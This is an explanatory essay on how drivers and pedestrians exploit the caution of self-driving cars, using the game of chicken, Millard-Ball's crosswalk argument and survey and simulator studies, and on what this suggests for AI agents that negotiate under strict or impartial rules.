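# How People Exploit Machines That Reliably Give Way, and What This Predicts for AI Agents

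## What does it mean to exploit a machine's caution?

Driverless cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people mostly follow rules that put caution first. The simplest such rule is an always-yield policy, under which the machine gives way whenever a person contests a space or a benefit, regardless of who has the right to it. Engineers write these rules to keep people safe, but the rules also give an advantage to anyone who knows about them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied what people do with that advantage on roads and in laboratory games played for money. The same issue now arises for AI agents, software systems that bargain, buy or answer messages on somebody's behalf, because their developers may hold them to rules that people do not follow.

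Suppose a man wants to cross a busy street in the middle of a block, where the cars have the right of way. He lets several cars go by because he can't tell whether the drivers have seen him or would brake if they had. Then a driverless taxi comes along and he steps out in front of it. The taxi stops and he crosses. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, imagines a similar case in Phoenix, where a man strolls across against the signal in front of a car run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

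The man in the street is pressing, which means claiming the way or the better share because one expects the other side to give in. He is also exploiting the taxi's caution. Exploitation here means gaining from a concession one expects the other side to make, while leaving that side, or the people it carries or serves, worse off. A pedestrian who stumbles off the kerb benefits from the same braking system but exploits nobody, because he was not counting on it.

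His expectation may also be wrong. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported that Waymo had set out to make its cars "confidently assertive", and quoted a company director who said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One man told her that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper in a crosswalk. "Always yields" is therefore a simplification for at least one large fleet. It is still useful because people take advantage of a car based on what they believe about it, and those beliefs can lag behind changes to its software.

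### Who pays

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which people played short money games with human or AI partners. It opens with a driver in heavy traffic who must decide whether to let someone in from a side road, then raises the question of what the driver would do if the other car were driverless and empty. Refusing to let the empty car in could still harm people. The car itself loses nothing by waiting, but if it is a taxi, its owner earns less when it completes fewer trips, and it may be on its way to a customer.

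The most obvious harm is to passengers, who usually lose time. Other road users can also be hurt when the car stops. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In six of them, another vehicle struck a Waymo from behind while it was yielding to a pedestrian or a vehicle. The count doesn't separate people who pressed the Waymo to yield from people who had the right to go first, so it can't show how often pressing is to blame.

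Small delays also add up. A robot among people may make little or no progress because its safety rules keep stopping it, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe how pedestrians can cause this once they learn that a robot always stops. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and senior author on the money-game experiments, similarly said in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if no driver lets driverless cars merge, the cars will form their own traffic jams at the side.

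When someone exploits an AI agent, the loss falls first on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If an agent sells a flat too cheaply, the owner loses money. Laboratory games capture this only in part. Karpus and colleagues ran one version in which the AI's winnings went to an institution it represented, but they caution that this differs from taking money from a particular person.

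### Acts that look alike

Press accounts of people "messing with" driverless cars group together acts that have little in common except that the car stops. Academic terms can be just as broad. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) borrows "griefing" from online gaming for public reactions ranging from curiosity to vandalism. To predict behaviour, it helps to ask what the person wanted.

Some people exploit a machine's caution to get somewhere sooner. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a TikTok video by Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin who goes first at stop signs when it is a Waymo's turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. One person's boast doesn't show how common the habit is, but it is a clear example of pressing, because she says both what she gains and why she expects it to work. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous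 Vehicles* (2019) uses the word "bully" for a similar driver in an online game, who takes a one-lane bridge first although the cautious car was closer and had the right of way. The word fits poorly, since such a driver wants to cross the bridge and may have no feelings about the car.

Others want to find out what the machine will do. Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each walk 20 times across the path of a small self-driving vehicle, which moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a human operator who could cut the power. The operator made three emergency stops. Afterwards, the walkers involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. The experiment counted an aborted crossing as a failure, so they gained nothing under its rules. Like Rojas's driving, their testing relied on a belief that somebody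 or something would stop in time.

Robot bullying is blocking, taunting, hitting or damaging a robot, with or without material gain. In SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), passenger Doug Fulop recounts how a man in San Francisco punched the windows of his Waymo for about six minutes and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". The car pulled away only once the man had moved far enough from it. The man gained no time or money, but the car's caution kept his targets in place.

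Some people block the cars in protest. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes Safe Street Rebel, a group that disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods as part of a campaign against the service's expansion. Protesters in Los Angeles set Waymos on fire in June 2025, which SFist mentions alongside the taunting. Arson doesn't depend on how a car drives, so it is weak evidence about what behavior an always-yield policy invites.

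Finally, some people only use a right of way that they already have. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk near his home. If they had stopped, he would not have been exploiting them, because the law already gave him the right of way. A count of "pedestrians who stepped in front of robotaxis" that included him would overstate exploitation.

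Real incidents can fit more than one of these categories. 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo* describes two men who blocked a car to get the passenger's phone number. This was pressing, because they used the car's caution as leverage, but by any ordinary standard they were also bullying the woman inside. Local custom can also make incidents harder to classify. Steve McNamara, who speaks for London's black-cab drivers, told Euronews (2026) that walking out in front of traffic is "a national hobby" in London. Londoners who do this to every car may be pressing, but their behavior tells us little about how people treat machines in particular. We learn more from pedestrians who wait for human drivers but walk out in front of driverless cars.

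### The game of chicken

Game theorists have a standard model for pressing. In the game of chicken, each side does best by pressing while the other yields, and both do worst if both press. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Karpus and colleagues used the payoffs below, in points worth two US cents each. Your points come first in each cell. (They call yielding "cooperation" and pressing "defection".)

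| | The other side yields | The other side presses |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| You press | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. If the other side yields, your best response is to press, which gets you 100 instead of 70, but if it presses, you do better to yield and get 20 instead of 0. Your choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that you think the other side will yield. Yielding gets you 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) on average and pressing gets you 100*p*, so pressing is better when *p* is above 0.4.

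On a real street, the bottom-right cell means injury or death. If your payoff there is a loss of 1,000 points instead of 0, pressing is the better choice only if *p* is above roughly 0.97. A pedestrian can rarely be that sure that a human driver will give way. He might be that sure of a machine with a known rule, so a cautious machine can lead people to press when they would never try it on a human driver.

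If the machine always yields, *p* is 1, and a person who presses gets 100 points while the machine's side gets 20. Compared with mutual yielding, the person gains 30 points and the machine's side loses 50, so pressing transfers 30 points and destroys another 20. Yielding is still by far the machine's best response once somebody is in the road. Its side loses out because people could predict that it would yield before they stepped off the kerb.

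A commitment visibly binds one's own future choice and so changes what others do. In the usual illustration, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the opponent. The opponent now faces a car that cannot swerve, and yields because yielding earns 20 points and pressing on earns 0. The first driver gets 100 points by giving up the option to swerve. An always-yield policy is also a commitment, but it leads the opponent to press on, since that earns 100 points and yielding earns only 70.

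A commitment works only if others believe it. The urban planner Adam Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around risk-averse cars. In an editorial on his argument, Hansen mentions a developer's suggestion that a car might "safely" lurch at people who step in its way. Hansen expects that this would scare pedestrians a few times, until they noticed that the car never followed through. In the money game, neither player could show the other a commitment, because they chose simultaneously and could not communicate. When a company publishes how its cars or agents behave, however, people can read the rule or learn it from experience before they make their own move.

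### Stricter codes and less partial codes

Two kinds of rule could make an AI agent that negotiates by email predictable in ways that cost its principal money, even though the agent cannot run anyone over.

An agent follows a stricter code when its rules forbid more, or excuse less, than the rules people live by. Suppose an agent that may never bluff is selling a used car for an owner who will accept $8,000, and a buyer offers $8,200. A human seller might falsely claim that somebody else has offered $9,000, which many people would regard as a normal part of bargaining, but the agent isn't allowed to. A buyer who knows this can believe everything the agent says, and may also learn something from what it declines to say.

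An agent that follows a less partial code has less freedom than a human agent to favour its principal over strangers. An estate agent is expected to get the best price for the seller, within the law, and to leave the buyer to look after their own finances. A software agent might instead have to weigh the other party's interests alongside its principal's. If the buyer says that paying another $500 would hurt, and the agent believes it, the agent has a reason to lower the price.

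Neither code is an always-yield policy. The agent that never bluffs can still refuse $8,200 and walk away, provided that it means it. It gives up only empty threats, and in chicken a real threat to press is the kind that works. An agent that weighs the other side's interests can come much closer to always yielding. Suppose the agent in the table counts each of the other side's points as worth *w* of its principal's. If the other side presses, yielding is better at any *w*. If the other side yields, yielding is worth 70 + 70*w* and pressing 100 + 20*w*, so yielding is better whenever *w* is above 0.6. An agent that gives strangers more than 60 per cent of the weight it gives its principal, and treats each encounter separately, will therefore yield in this game whatever the other side does. A counterpart who understands its rules can treat it exactly as Rojas treats a Waymo, even though those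 rules don't include "always yield".

How people treat yielding cars may predict how they will treat such agents, because in both cases pressing is the best response to a machine known to concede. Karpus and colleagues also use the term algorithm exploitation for people's greater willingness to exploit a cooperative machine than an equally cooperative person, and if that willingness is general, it should extend to agents. But a pedestrian who misjudges a car risks injury, while a buyer who misjudges an agent loses a deal and can write again tomorrow. The pedestrian may also see a passenger in the car, whereas the buyer can't see the person the agent represents. And many people who stop cars are curious, angry or within their rights, so their behaviour may have little to do with how people haggle.

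## Why does a machine that always yields lose the game of chicken?

With the payoffs in the table above, chicken has two stable outcomes. Either you press and the other side yields, or you yield and the other side presses. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The payoffs don't determine which outcome occurs, but on real streets local custom often does. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts residents of Rome, who cross a busy street calmly, with tourists who hesitate and then dash because they don't know how the drivers will behave.

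Players with no custom to follow can end up in a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Each yields with probability 0.4 and presses with probability 0.6. Against such an opponent, yielding earns 70 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6 = 40 points on average and pressing earns 100 × 0.4 = 40, so neither player gains by changing these odds. Both do badly, because in 36 per cent of encounters they both press and get nothing. If each player lost 1,000 points in a crash, each would yield about 97 per cent of the time and earn about 69 points on average, and fewer than one encounter in 1,000 would end in a crash.

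Against a machine known to yield every time, a person presses and gets 100 points, while the machine's side gets 20. If both chose at random, each would get 40. The machine loses in the sense that it gets the smaller share, but the combined total rises from 80 to 120 because nobody crashes. A city that cared only about the total would prefer the machine that always yields, though its passengers might not, since their share falls by half.

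### Commitment in reverse

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the tactic of throwing away the steering wheel in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Schelling (1956) asks which of two dynamite trucks will back up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather back up than explode and knows the other would too, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Speeding up until it is too late to stop works the same way as throwing out the wheel, as long as the other driver realises that the truck can't stop.

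Schelling borrows the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to mean the final opportunity to prevent an accident. Once the speeding driver can no longer prevent a crash, the last clear chance belongs to the other driver, who will yield to avoid one. To win a dispute over who goes first, you want the other side to have the last clear chance.

A car that always yields has the last clear chance to avoid a collision and is certain to take it. A pedestrian can benefit without being cunning, by stepping off the kerb while looking at his phone, which leaves only the car able to react. Sounding the horn in advance may not help, since a threat can't deter someone who doesn't notice it.

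Being bound by rules can help or hurt a bargainer, depending on the rules. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and then cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the agent's lack of discretion helps the buyer, because the seller gains nothing by holding out for more. If the agent were instead bound to accept any price, a seller who knew this could charge as much as they liked.

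The order of moves makes the car's position look even worse. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) model a game in which a pedestrian decides whether to cross, and then the car either keeps going or brakes. They solve it by backward induction, working out the last decision first. Once the pedestrian is in the road, the car does best to brake, and the pedestrian foresees this and crosses.

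The same reasoning applies to a human driver who is sober, attentive and mainly concerned with avoiding a crash, since that driver will also brake for a person in the road. But pedestrians mostly don't step out in front of human drivers, because they can't be sure the driver is sober and attentive.

### Millard-Ball's crosswalk

That doubt is central to the best-known application of chicken to driverless cars, Adam Millard-Ball's paper "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities", whose argument he describes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). The players are a pedestrian who wants to cross and the driver of an approaching car. The pedestrian can step out, wait for a gap or take a longer route, and the driver can yield or keep going. Stepping out saves the pedestrian time but risks injury or death. Everyone who crosses has to answer the paper's question, "what are the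 odds of survival?", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

Millard-Ball argues that on most streets today pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be distracted or drunk. A few drivers might be sociopaths, who he says play chicken well because they would rather die than lose. Nearly all drivers would stop, but pedestrians can't tell which ones wouldn't, so they wait for careful drivers too, which saves those drivers time.

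Pedestrians can be sure a driverless car will yield if they know that it reliably detects people, obeys the law, avoids risk and has room to stop. Manufacturers have a financial reason to build such cars. According to *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's, Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their driverless vehicles, which pushes them to avoid any contact with pedestrians or cyclists.

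Millard-Ball describes three ways cities might develop. In the first, which he calls pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like, and cars drop their passengers at the edge of the busiest districts. In the second, governments protect the flow of traffic by removing crosswalks, putting fences along the pavement and fining jaywalkers, and the law makes pedestrians who break the rules mostly liable for collisions. In the third, people keep driving themselves because driverless cars are too slow in town. The third scenario follows directly from the game, since pedestrians can't be sure that a human driver will yield.

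He doesn't treat the first scenario as a disaster. A passenger might feel as if the car were "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", but the same street could be a pleasant place to walk. Some of the change wouldn't be exploitation, because pedestrians would be using a right of way that they now give up out of fear.

### How unreliable must a driver be?

A short calculation shows how much doubt it takes to keep somebody on the kerb. Let *b* be the time that a pedestrian saves by crossing first, *L* the cost to him of a collision, measured in the same units, and *q* the chance that the car does not yield. If he steps out, he gains *b* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*. Stepping out therefore pays when (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *qL*, which is the same as

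*q* < *b* / (*b* + *L*).

With the money game's gain of 30 points and loss of 20, the formula gives the threshold found earlier.

Suppose that crossing a street first saves 10 seconds and that a collision is as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The threshold is then about one in a million. These numbers and the failure rates below are illustrative, although Soni and Fox suggest that people would value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds.

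| | Chance that the car does not yield | Average loss from stepping out | Average net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1 in 100,000 | 100 seconds | lose about 90 seconds |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | break even |
| Machine | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 seconds | gain about 9.9 seconds |

The human driver in this example yields 99,999 times out of 100,000 but still deters the pedestrian, because the possible loss is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs saving 10 seconds. Nobody would deliberately build that chance of error into a machine, but a machine without it doesn't deter the pedestrian.

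Once a machine is well past the threshold, making it even safer hardly changes the incentive. A perfect machine would add only a tenth of a second to the pedestrian's average gain. The manufacturer would have to let the car fail more than 100 times as often to restore the deterrent through unreliability alone. Injuries wouldn't necessarily rise if people stepped out more often, because at these failure rates they would have to do so 1,000 times as often before the machine hit as many of them as the human driver does.

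A pedestrian can't measure a *q* this small from personal experience. Someone who stepped out in front of a car five times a day would need about 55 years to do it 100,000 times, so he can't learn that way whether a car fails once in 100,000 times or once in 100 million. He has to rely on the car's reputation, news reports and what he sees other people get away with. One widely reported death could make people cautious again even if the cars were as safe as before.

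The size of *L* also depends on the machine. With Soni and Fox's very slow vehicle, the volunteers' behaviour best fitted an *L* of only three seconds. That estimate comes from a more elaborate model, Sequential Chicken, and may partly reflect a dislike of the vehicle coming too close. In the simpler formula, with a gain of 10 seconds, it gives a threshold of about 77 per cent, so people would step in front of such a vehicle even if they thought it more likely than not to keep going. Occasional failures to yield therefore can't be relied on to stop people from stepping in front of a slow, light delivery robot.

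### When pressing pays

The argument depends on the pedestrian knowing what kind of car is coming. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Volvo chose not to mark the driverless cars in its pilot programme, and a pedestrian who can't tell them from other Volvos has to allow for a human driver. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets* reports Millard-Ball's condition that either pedestrians can recognise the cars or there are "sufficiently few human drivers in the mix". The argument therefore requires most traffic to be automated only if pedestrians can't tell which cars are driverless.

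The example suggests what "sufficiently few" might mean. If every car looks the same, the pedestrian faces an average of the two failure rates, which stays below one in a million only if humans drive fewer than about a tenth of the cars. If he can recognise a robotaxi, a single one is enough to tempt him to step out. But streets often have more than one lane, so he may still face the risk from a human driver in the next lane as he finishes crossing.

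The car must also be able to stop. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car travels about 5.5 metres before it starts to slow. A person who steps out 10 metres ahead is therefore in danger however cautious the software is. At 60 km/h, the braking distance alone is about 20 metres.

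A pedestrian can make an always-yielding car give way only when it is within a certain range of distances. In Michieli and Badia's example, the pedestrian needs about 2.67 seconds to cross, and a car at 40 km/h covers about 30 metres in that time. If the car is farther away than that, he can cross without making it brake. If it is nearer than about 14 metres, it can't stop before reaching him. A wet road or a parked van that hides the pedestrian makes the range smaller.

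Finally, the law can deter people from stepping in front of the car. If the car almost never fails to stop, stepping out carries little risk and saves 10 seconds, so an average penalty of more than 10 seconds would outweigh the benefit. Suppose a jaywalking ticket is as unwelcome as losing 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. The police would then need to ticket just over one such crossing in 1,000. That requires officers or cameras where people cross, but it doesn't require anyone to get hurt.

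Changing who is liable after a crash would affect the pedestrian's decision much less. The Drive mentions that lawmakers might absolve driverless cars of responsibility when the other party broke the rules, which would raise the pedestrian's *L*. But with a failure rate of one in 100 million, even a tenfold increase in *L* raises his average loss only from 0.1 seconds to 1 second, so he still gains by stepping out. Liability could matter more through its effect on the manufacturer. A company that no longer had to pay for such collisions would have less reason to make its cars so cautious, and pedestrians who understood that would have more reason to wait.

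### The freezing robot problem

One pedestrian who pushes ahead delays a car by a few seconds, but many of them together can keep it from making progress, which is called the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) attributes the name to Trautman and Krause (2010). The paper describes a typical safety system that stops the vehicle whenever its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, detects a nearby obstruction. The system does not distinguish someone who has stumbled from someone who is counting on it to stop.

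Suppose each person who steps out holds the car up for five seconds. One person a minute stops the car for about 8 per cent of the time, and twelve a minute, one after another, stop it completely. None of the twelve has to want this. Each saves 10 seconds and has no personal reason to think about the other eleven or the car's passengers. A crowd leaving a stadium could have the same effect without anyone exploiting the car.

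Other road users have the same incentive as pedestrians. Millard-Ball expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane and driverless cars to cut in front of each other, since both can rely on driverless cars to brake. Universal caution is unstable even on a road without people, because if every other car always yields, a manufacturer whose cars press on will earn 100 points per encounter in the payoff table instead of 70. He suggested, according to The Drive, that a Honda might cut off a Toyota but not another Honda.

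Camara and Fox conclude that driverless vehicles will make no progress in busy areas if all pedestrians respond optimally to them. This conclusion depends heavily on its condition, because the calculation shows what a pedestrian would gain by refusing to give way, but not how many pedestrians will want that gain enough to take it.

### Why people may not take the advantage

People often turn down gains of this kind. When Karpus and colleagues had people play chicken for money, 69 per cent yielded to a human partner and 56 per cent to an AI, although the mixed equilibrium predicts 40 per cent. Even among players who expected the AI to yield, 57 per cent yielded too, each giving up the chance of another 30 points, worth 60 cents. The AI copied the choices of human players, so it didn't always yield, and some players may have been playing safe. But anyone who thought the AI was more likely than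 not to yield would have earned more on average by pressing.

*Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* reports a similar result from an experiment that was closer to a real street. It connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator, so that 32 pairs of people met at virtual crossings without traffic lights. The pairs behaved very differently from one another, and their behaviour did not match the Nash equilibrium. A model that allowed for more realistic human behaviour had 70 per cent less prediction error than a baseline model at marked crossings and 67 per cent less at unmarked ones. The result is evidence against using the equilibrium as a forecast, but because the driver and the pedestrian were both human, it doesn't show how people treat a machine that they know will stop.

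The table also describes a single encounter, whereas people who share roads have habits. Drivers often take turns giving way at junctions by tacit agreement, as Shirado (2023) notes in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Two players who alternated in the money game would average 60 points each, compared with 40 if they chose at random. A car that always yields can't enforce such an arrangement, because it gives way even when it is its turn to go. It gets its turn only if the other driver is willing to wait for a car that would have let him through.

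## Do drivers and pedestrians press self-driving cars in surveys and experiments?

A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi may do it because the taxi is a machine, or because it leaves long gaps and brakes early. If its driving is the reason, the driver would also cut in front of a nervous learner. Experimenters can separate these explanations by labeling a car "self-driving" while it drives like every other car, or by making it drive more cautiously without a label. The explanations are hard to separate in a survey because respondents have to imagine how the car drives.

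### What drivers say they would do

For *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Tennant, Howard and colleagues surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries on behalf of the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear. They also held six focus groups with 48 people in total. One British participant said of driverless cars, "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* presented such remarks as survey answers from aggressive drivers. Focus groups can show that the idea occurs to people, but not how many share it.

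The survey itself offers only indirect evidence. A quarter of respondents said they at least sometimes force their way into a merging queue, and 64 per cent of them were in the top half of a scale of openness to driverless cars. If the halves were equal in size, about 45 per cent of the other respondents were in the top half. Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may find the cars easier to deal with than other people. But the scale combined 14 answers on topics such as safety, reliability and the enjoyment of driving, so a pushy driver could score highly just by thinking the cars were safe.

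For *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) gave 998 drivers in China and South Korea a questionnaire on 11 aggressive acts. Some drivers imagined doing these things to a human driver and others to an automated car, and they rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do each. Overall, the drivers who imagined an automated car reported a greater intention to bully it.

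The questionnaire covers more than pressing. In one scenario, the respondent is stuck behind a slow car in the middle of three lanes and can save time by overtaking it on the right, which doesn't require the slow car to give way. The definition of bullying also included violent acts meant to damage another vehicle, which people might commit out of hostility. But general dislike of the technology explains little of the result, since drivers' attitudes to automated cars accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in their intention to bully them (a correlation of −0.087).

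Drivers may instead see such behaviour as less wrong when the victim is a machine. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, 956 people watched a video, filmed from inside a car, of the vehicle ahead suddenly braking hard. The researchers told some viewers that the filming car was automated and others that a person was driving it. Liu reports in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022) that viewers condemned the braking less when the questions named the victim as an automated car rather than a human driver.

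The same research group also asked drivers about nine ordinary situations, such as whether they would keep their distance from the car ahead. Drivers said they would be about as polite or impolite to automated cars as to human-driven ones. Liu suggests that people may apply the same etiquette to automated cars in everyday driving, or that the type of car didn't stand out enough in the questions. Either way, drivers who say they would bully an automated car don't necessarily expect to treat it worse in general.

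### Label and driving style in the simulator

In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) tested something much closer to the game of chicken. Seventeen drivers, with an average age of 26, waited at stop signs in a driving simulator while traffic passed at 50 km/h. Each stream of traffic had one gap wide enough to enter, but taking it would force the next car to brake. At half of the junctions that car was labelled as automated, and the researchers had told the drivers that automated cars drove defensively to avoid collisions. All the cars actually drove the same way, so any difference in the drivers' behaviour came from the label and what they had been told about it.

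| | Entered in front of a human driver | Entered in front of an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Time limit, with a cash reward for meeting it | 69.4% | 89.0% |

Under the time limit, drivers entered the gap about 20 percentage points more often when the next car was automated. Without it, they did so slightly less often, but the difference was about six decisions out of 85 and could easily be chance. As the earlier formula implies, believing that a car would brake wasn't enough to make drivers cut in front of it when they were in no hurry.

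The result under time pressure is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.002 suggests. The test treats 168 decisions as independent, but 17 people made them, about ten each. Four drivers who always went in front of automated cars and never in front of human drivers could have produced the whole difference. Later accounts sometimes leave out the time limit, which makes the finding sound more general than it is. For example, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiment as showing that drivers entered gaps more often in front of automated cars.

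*Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that varied both the cars' labels and their driving style. In a simulator, 95 drivers pulled out from a side road at T-junctions. In the mixed traffic, half of the cars were automated. "Defensive" automated cars followed 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead and "aggressive" ones 1.5 seconds behind, which drivers could observe on the roads leading to the junctions. The researchers then estimated the critical gap, the shortest gap in traffic that a driver would accept. A shorter critical gap means bolder driving.

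| Automated cars in the traffic | Could drivers recognise them? | Average critical gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.43 seconds |
| Driving like human drivers | Yes | 6.33 seconds |
| Defensive | No | 6.53 seconds |
| Aggressive | No | 6.31 seconds |
| Defensive | Yes | 6.15 seconds, in front of an automated car |
| Aggressive | Yes | 6.86 seconds, in front of an automated car |

The label made little difference when the automated cars drove like people. The average critical gap in mixed traffic was only 0.1 seconds shorter than in all-human traffic, while individual gaps typically varied by about 1.5 seconds. The mixed-traffic average includes gaps in front of human-driven cars, which could hide part of a label effect.

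Driving style mattered more when drivers could tell which cars were automated. They accepted gaps 0.71 seconds shorter in front of recognisable defensive cars than in front of recognisable aggressive ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The style of the automated cars made no significant difference to the gaps drivers accepted in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic. Drivers therefore seem to have used the label mainly to identify which cars drove cautiously. When they couldn't recognise the automated cars, they were slightly bolder in the aggressive traffic, but that difference only just reached significance and was one of a dozen comparisons.

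The result looks less like exploitation when compared with all-human traffic. Drivers accepted gaps 0.28 seconds shorter in front of recognisable defensive cars than in all-human traffic, but wanted gaps 0.43 seconds longer in front of recognisable aggressive ones. More than half of the difference between the two styles therefore came from extra caution around the aggressive cars. Even these weren't very assertive, since their 1.5-second following gap matched the longest kept by any simulated human driver. Reddy and colleagues renamed them "less defensive" in 2025. The styles also differed in following distance rather than willingness to yield, so the experiment didn't directly test an always-yield policy.

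The 2025 paper estimated how drivers' choices would affect traffic, but it added no new behavioural evidence. *Driving simulator dataset on human driven vehicles' gap acceptance behaviour* (Reddy, Farah and Hoogendoorn, 2025) reports that the team had gathered the data in 2020. The researchers put models of the drivers' choices into a simulation of a T-junction where up to three-quarters of the cars were automated. As the automated share rose, drivers on the side road waited longer. A model that ignored how people adapt to automated cars underestimated these delays by up to 75 per cent. In at least some conditions, then, adapting meant waiting longer, which is the opposite of what Millard-Ball expects of pedestrians.

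A simulator trial for the British GATEway project also found no significant difference between the gaps that drivers accepted in front of automated and human-driven cars, according to TRL, a transport research company. Drivers did pull into smaller gaps when the traffic contained more automated cars, so they may have been responding to the traffic as a whole rather than picking out particular cars to press.

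Research on pedestrians often uses virtual reality. Large, Harvey and colleagues observe in *On face value* (2025) that these studies commonly put one pedestrian in front of one approaching car. This gives researchers close control but leaves out pressures such as running late or having friends who are already crossing. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), Soni, Reddy and colleagues found no consensus in earlier work on whether recognising a car as automated changes how pedestrians and cyclists behave. They mention one experiment in which cyclists yielded to automated cars more often after reading negative information about these cars.

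Camara and Fox are more confident. They say a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model all show that pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always yield, though the model is a calculation, not an observation of behaviour.

### Staged encounters on real roads

Soni and colleagues also ran their own test on a quiet road in the Netherlands, with 18 men who drove their own cars. Each man encountered the same Toyota Prius, driven by the same professional driver. In some runs it looked like an ordinary car, and in others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. The driver held the bottom of the steering wheel in the self-driving runs to make his hands harder to see, and tried to drive identically in both versions. The researchers told participants how to tell the two versions apart, and all said afterwards that they could.

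In each run, the participant waited in a parking lot while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants indicated significantly smaller gaps for the "self-driving" Prius, even before the researchers described how it behaved. But nobody pulled out, so the measure is closer to a survey answer than to pressing.

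Halfway through the self-driving runs, the researchers gave participants information about the car. Nine men read that it avoided risks and could accurately predict what other road users would do. Their average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. Eight others read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. The two groups' averages already differed by about two seconds before they read anything, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the information.

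The overtaking results are more persuasive because participants actually overtook the car. When the Prius slowed down, they passed it and moved back into the lane in front of it. They left an average of 1.3 seconds between the cars if they had read the positive description, compared with 1.7 seconds for the self-driving Prius before any description. However, the label made no significant difference to how closely they followed the Prius. Half kept further back from the self-driving version and half kept closer.

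Soni and colleagues point out that a driver who pulls in front of another car leaves it to that car to keep a safe distance, while a driver who follows has to keep the distance himself. Participants pressed the Prius more only where it would have had to brake, as you would expect if they were relying on its caution. This difference also makes following distance a poor measure of pressing. The studies that Reddy and colleagues reviewed in 2025 disagree on whether people follow automated cars more closely or stay further back, and two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same Waymo recordings.

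Participants in the Prius test, like those in Soni and Fox's experiment with a slow self-driving vehicle, knew that a human was on board. They said they felt safe because the professional driver could take over if something went wrong, which may be why the negative information had so little effect. Because they were relying on the driver as well as the car's caution, people might be less bold with an empty car.

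In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem by hiding the driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. They drove a Volkswagen with "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers around the Stanford campus, without telling passers-by about the experiment in advance. Their cameras recorded 67 people who encountered the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

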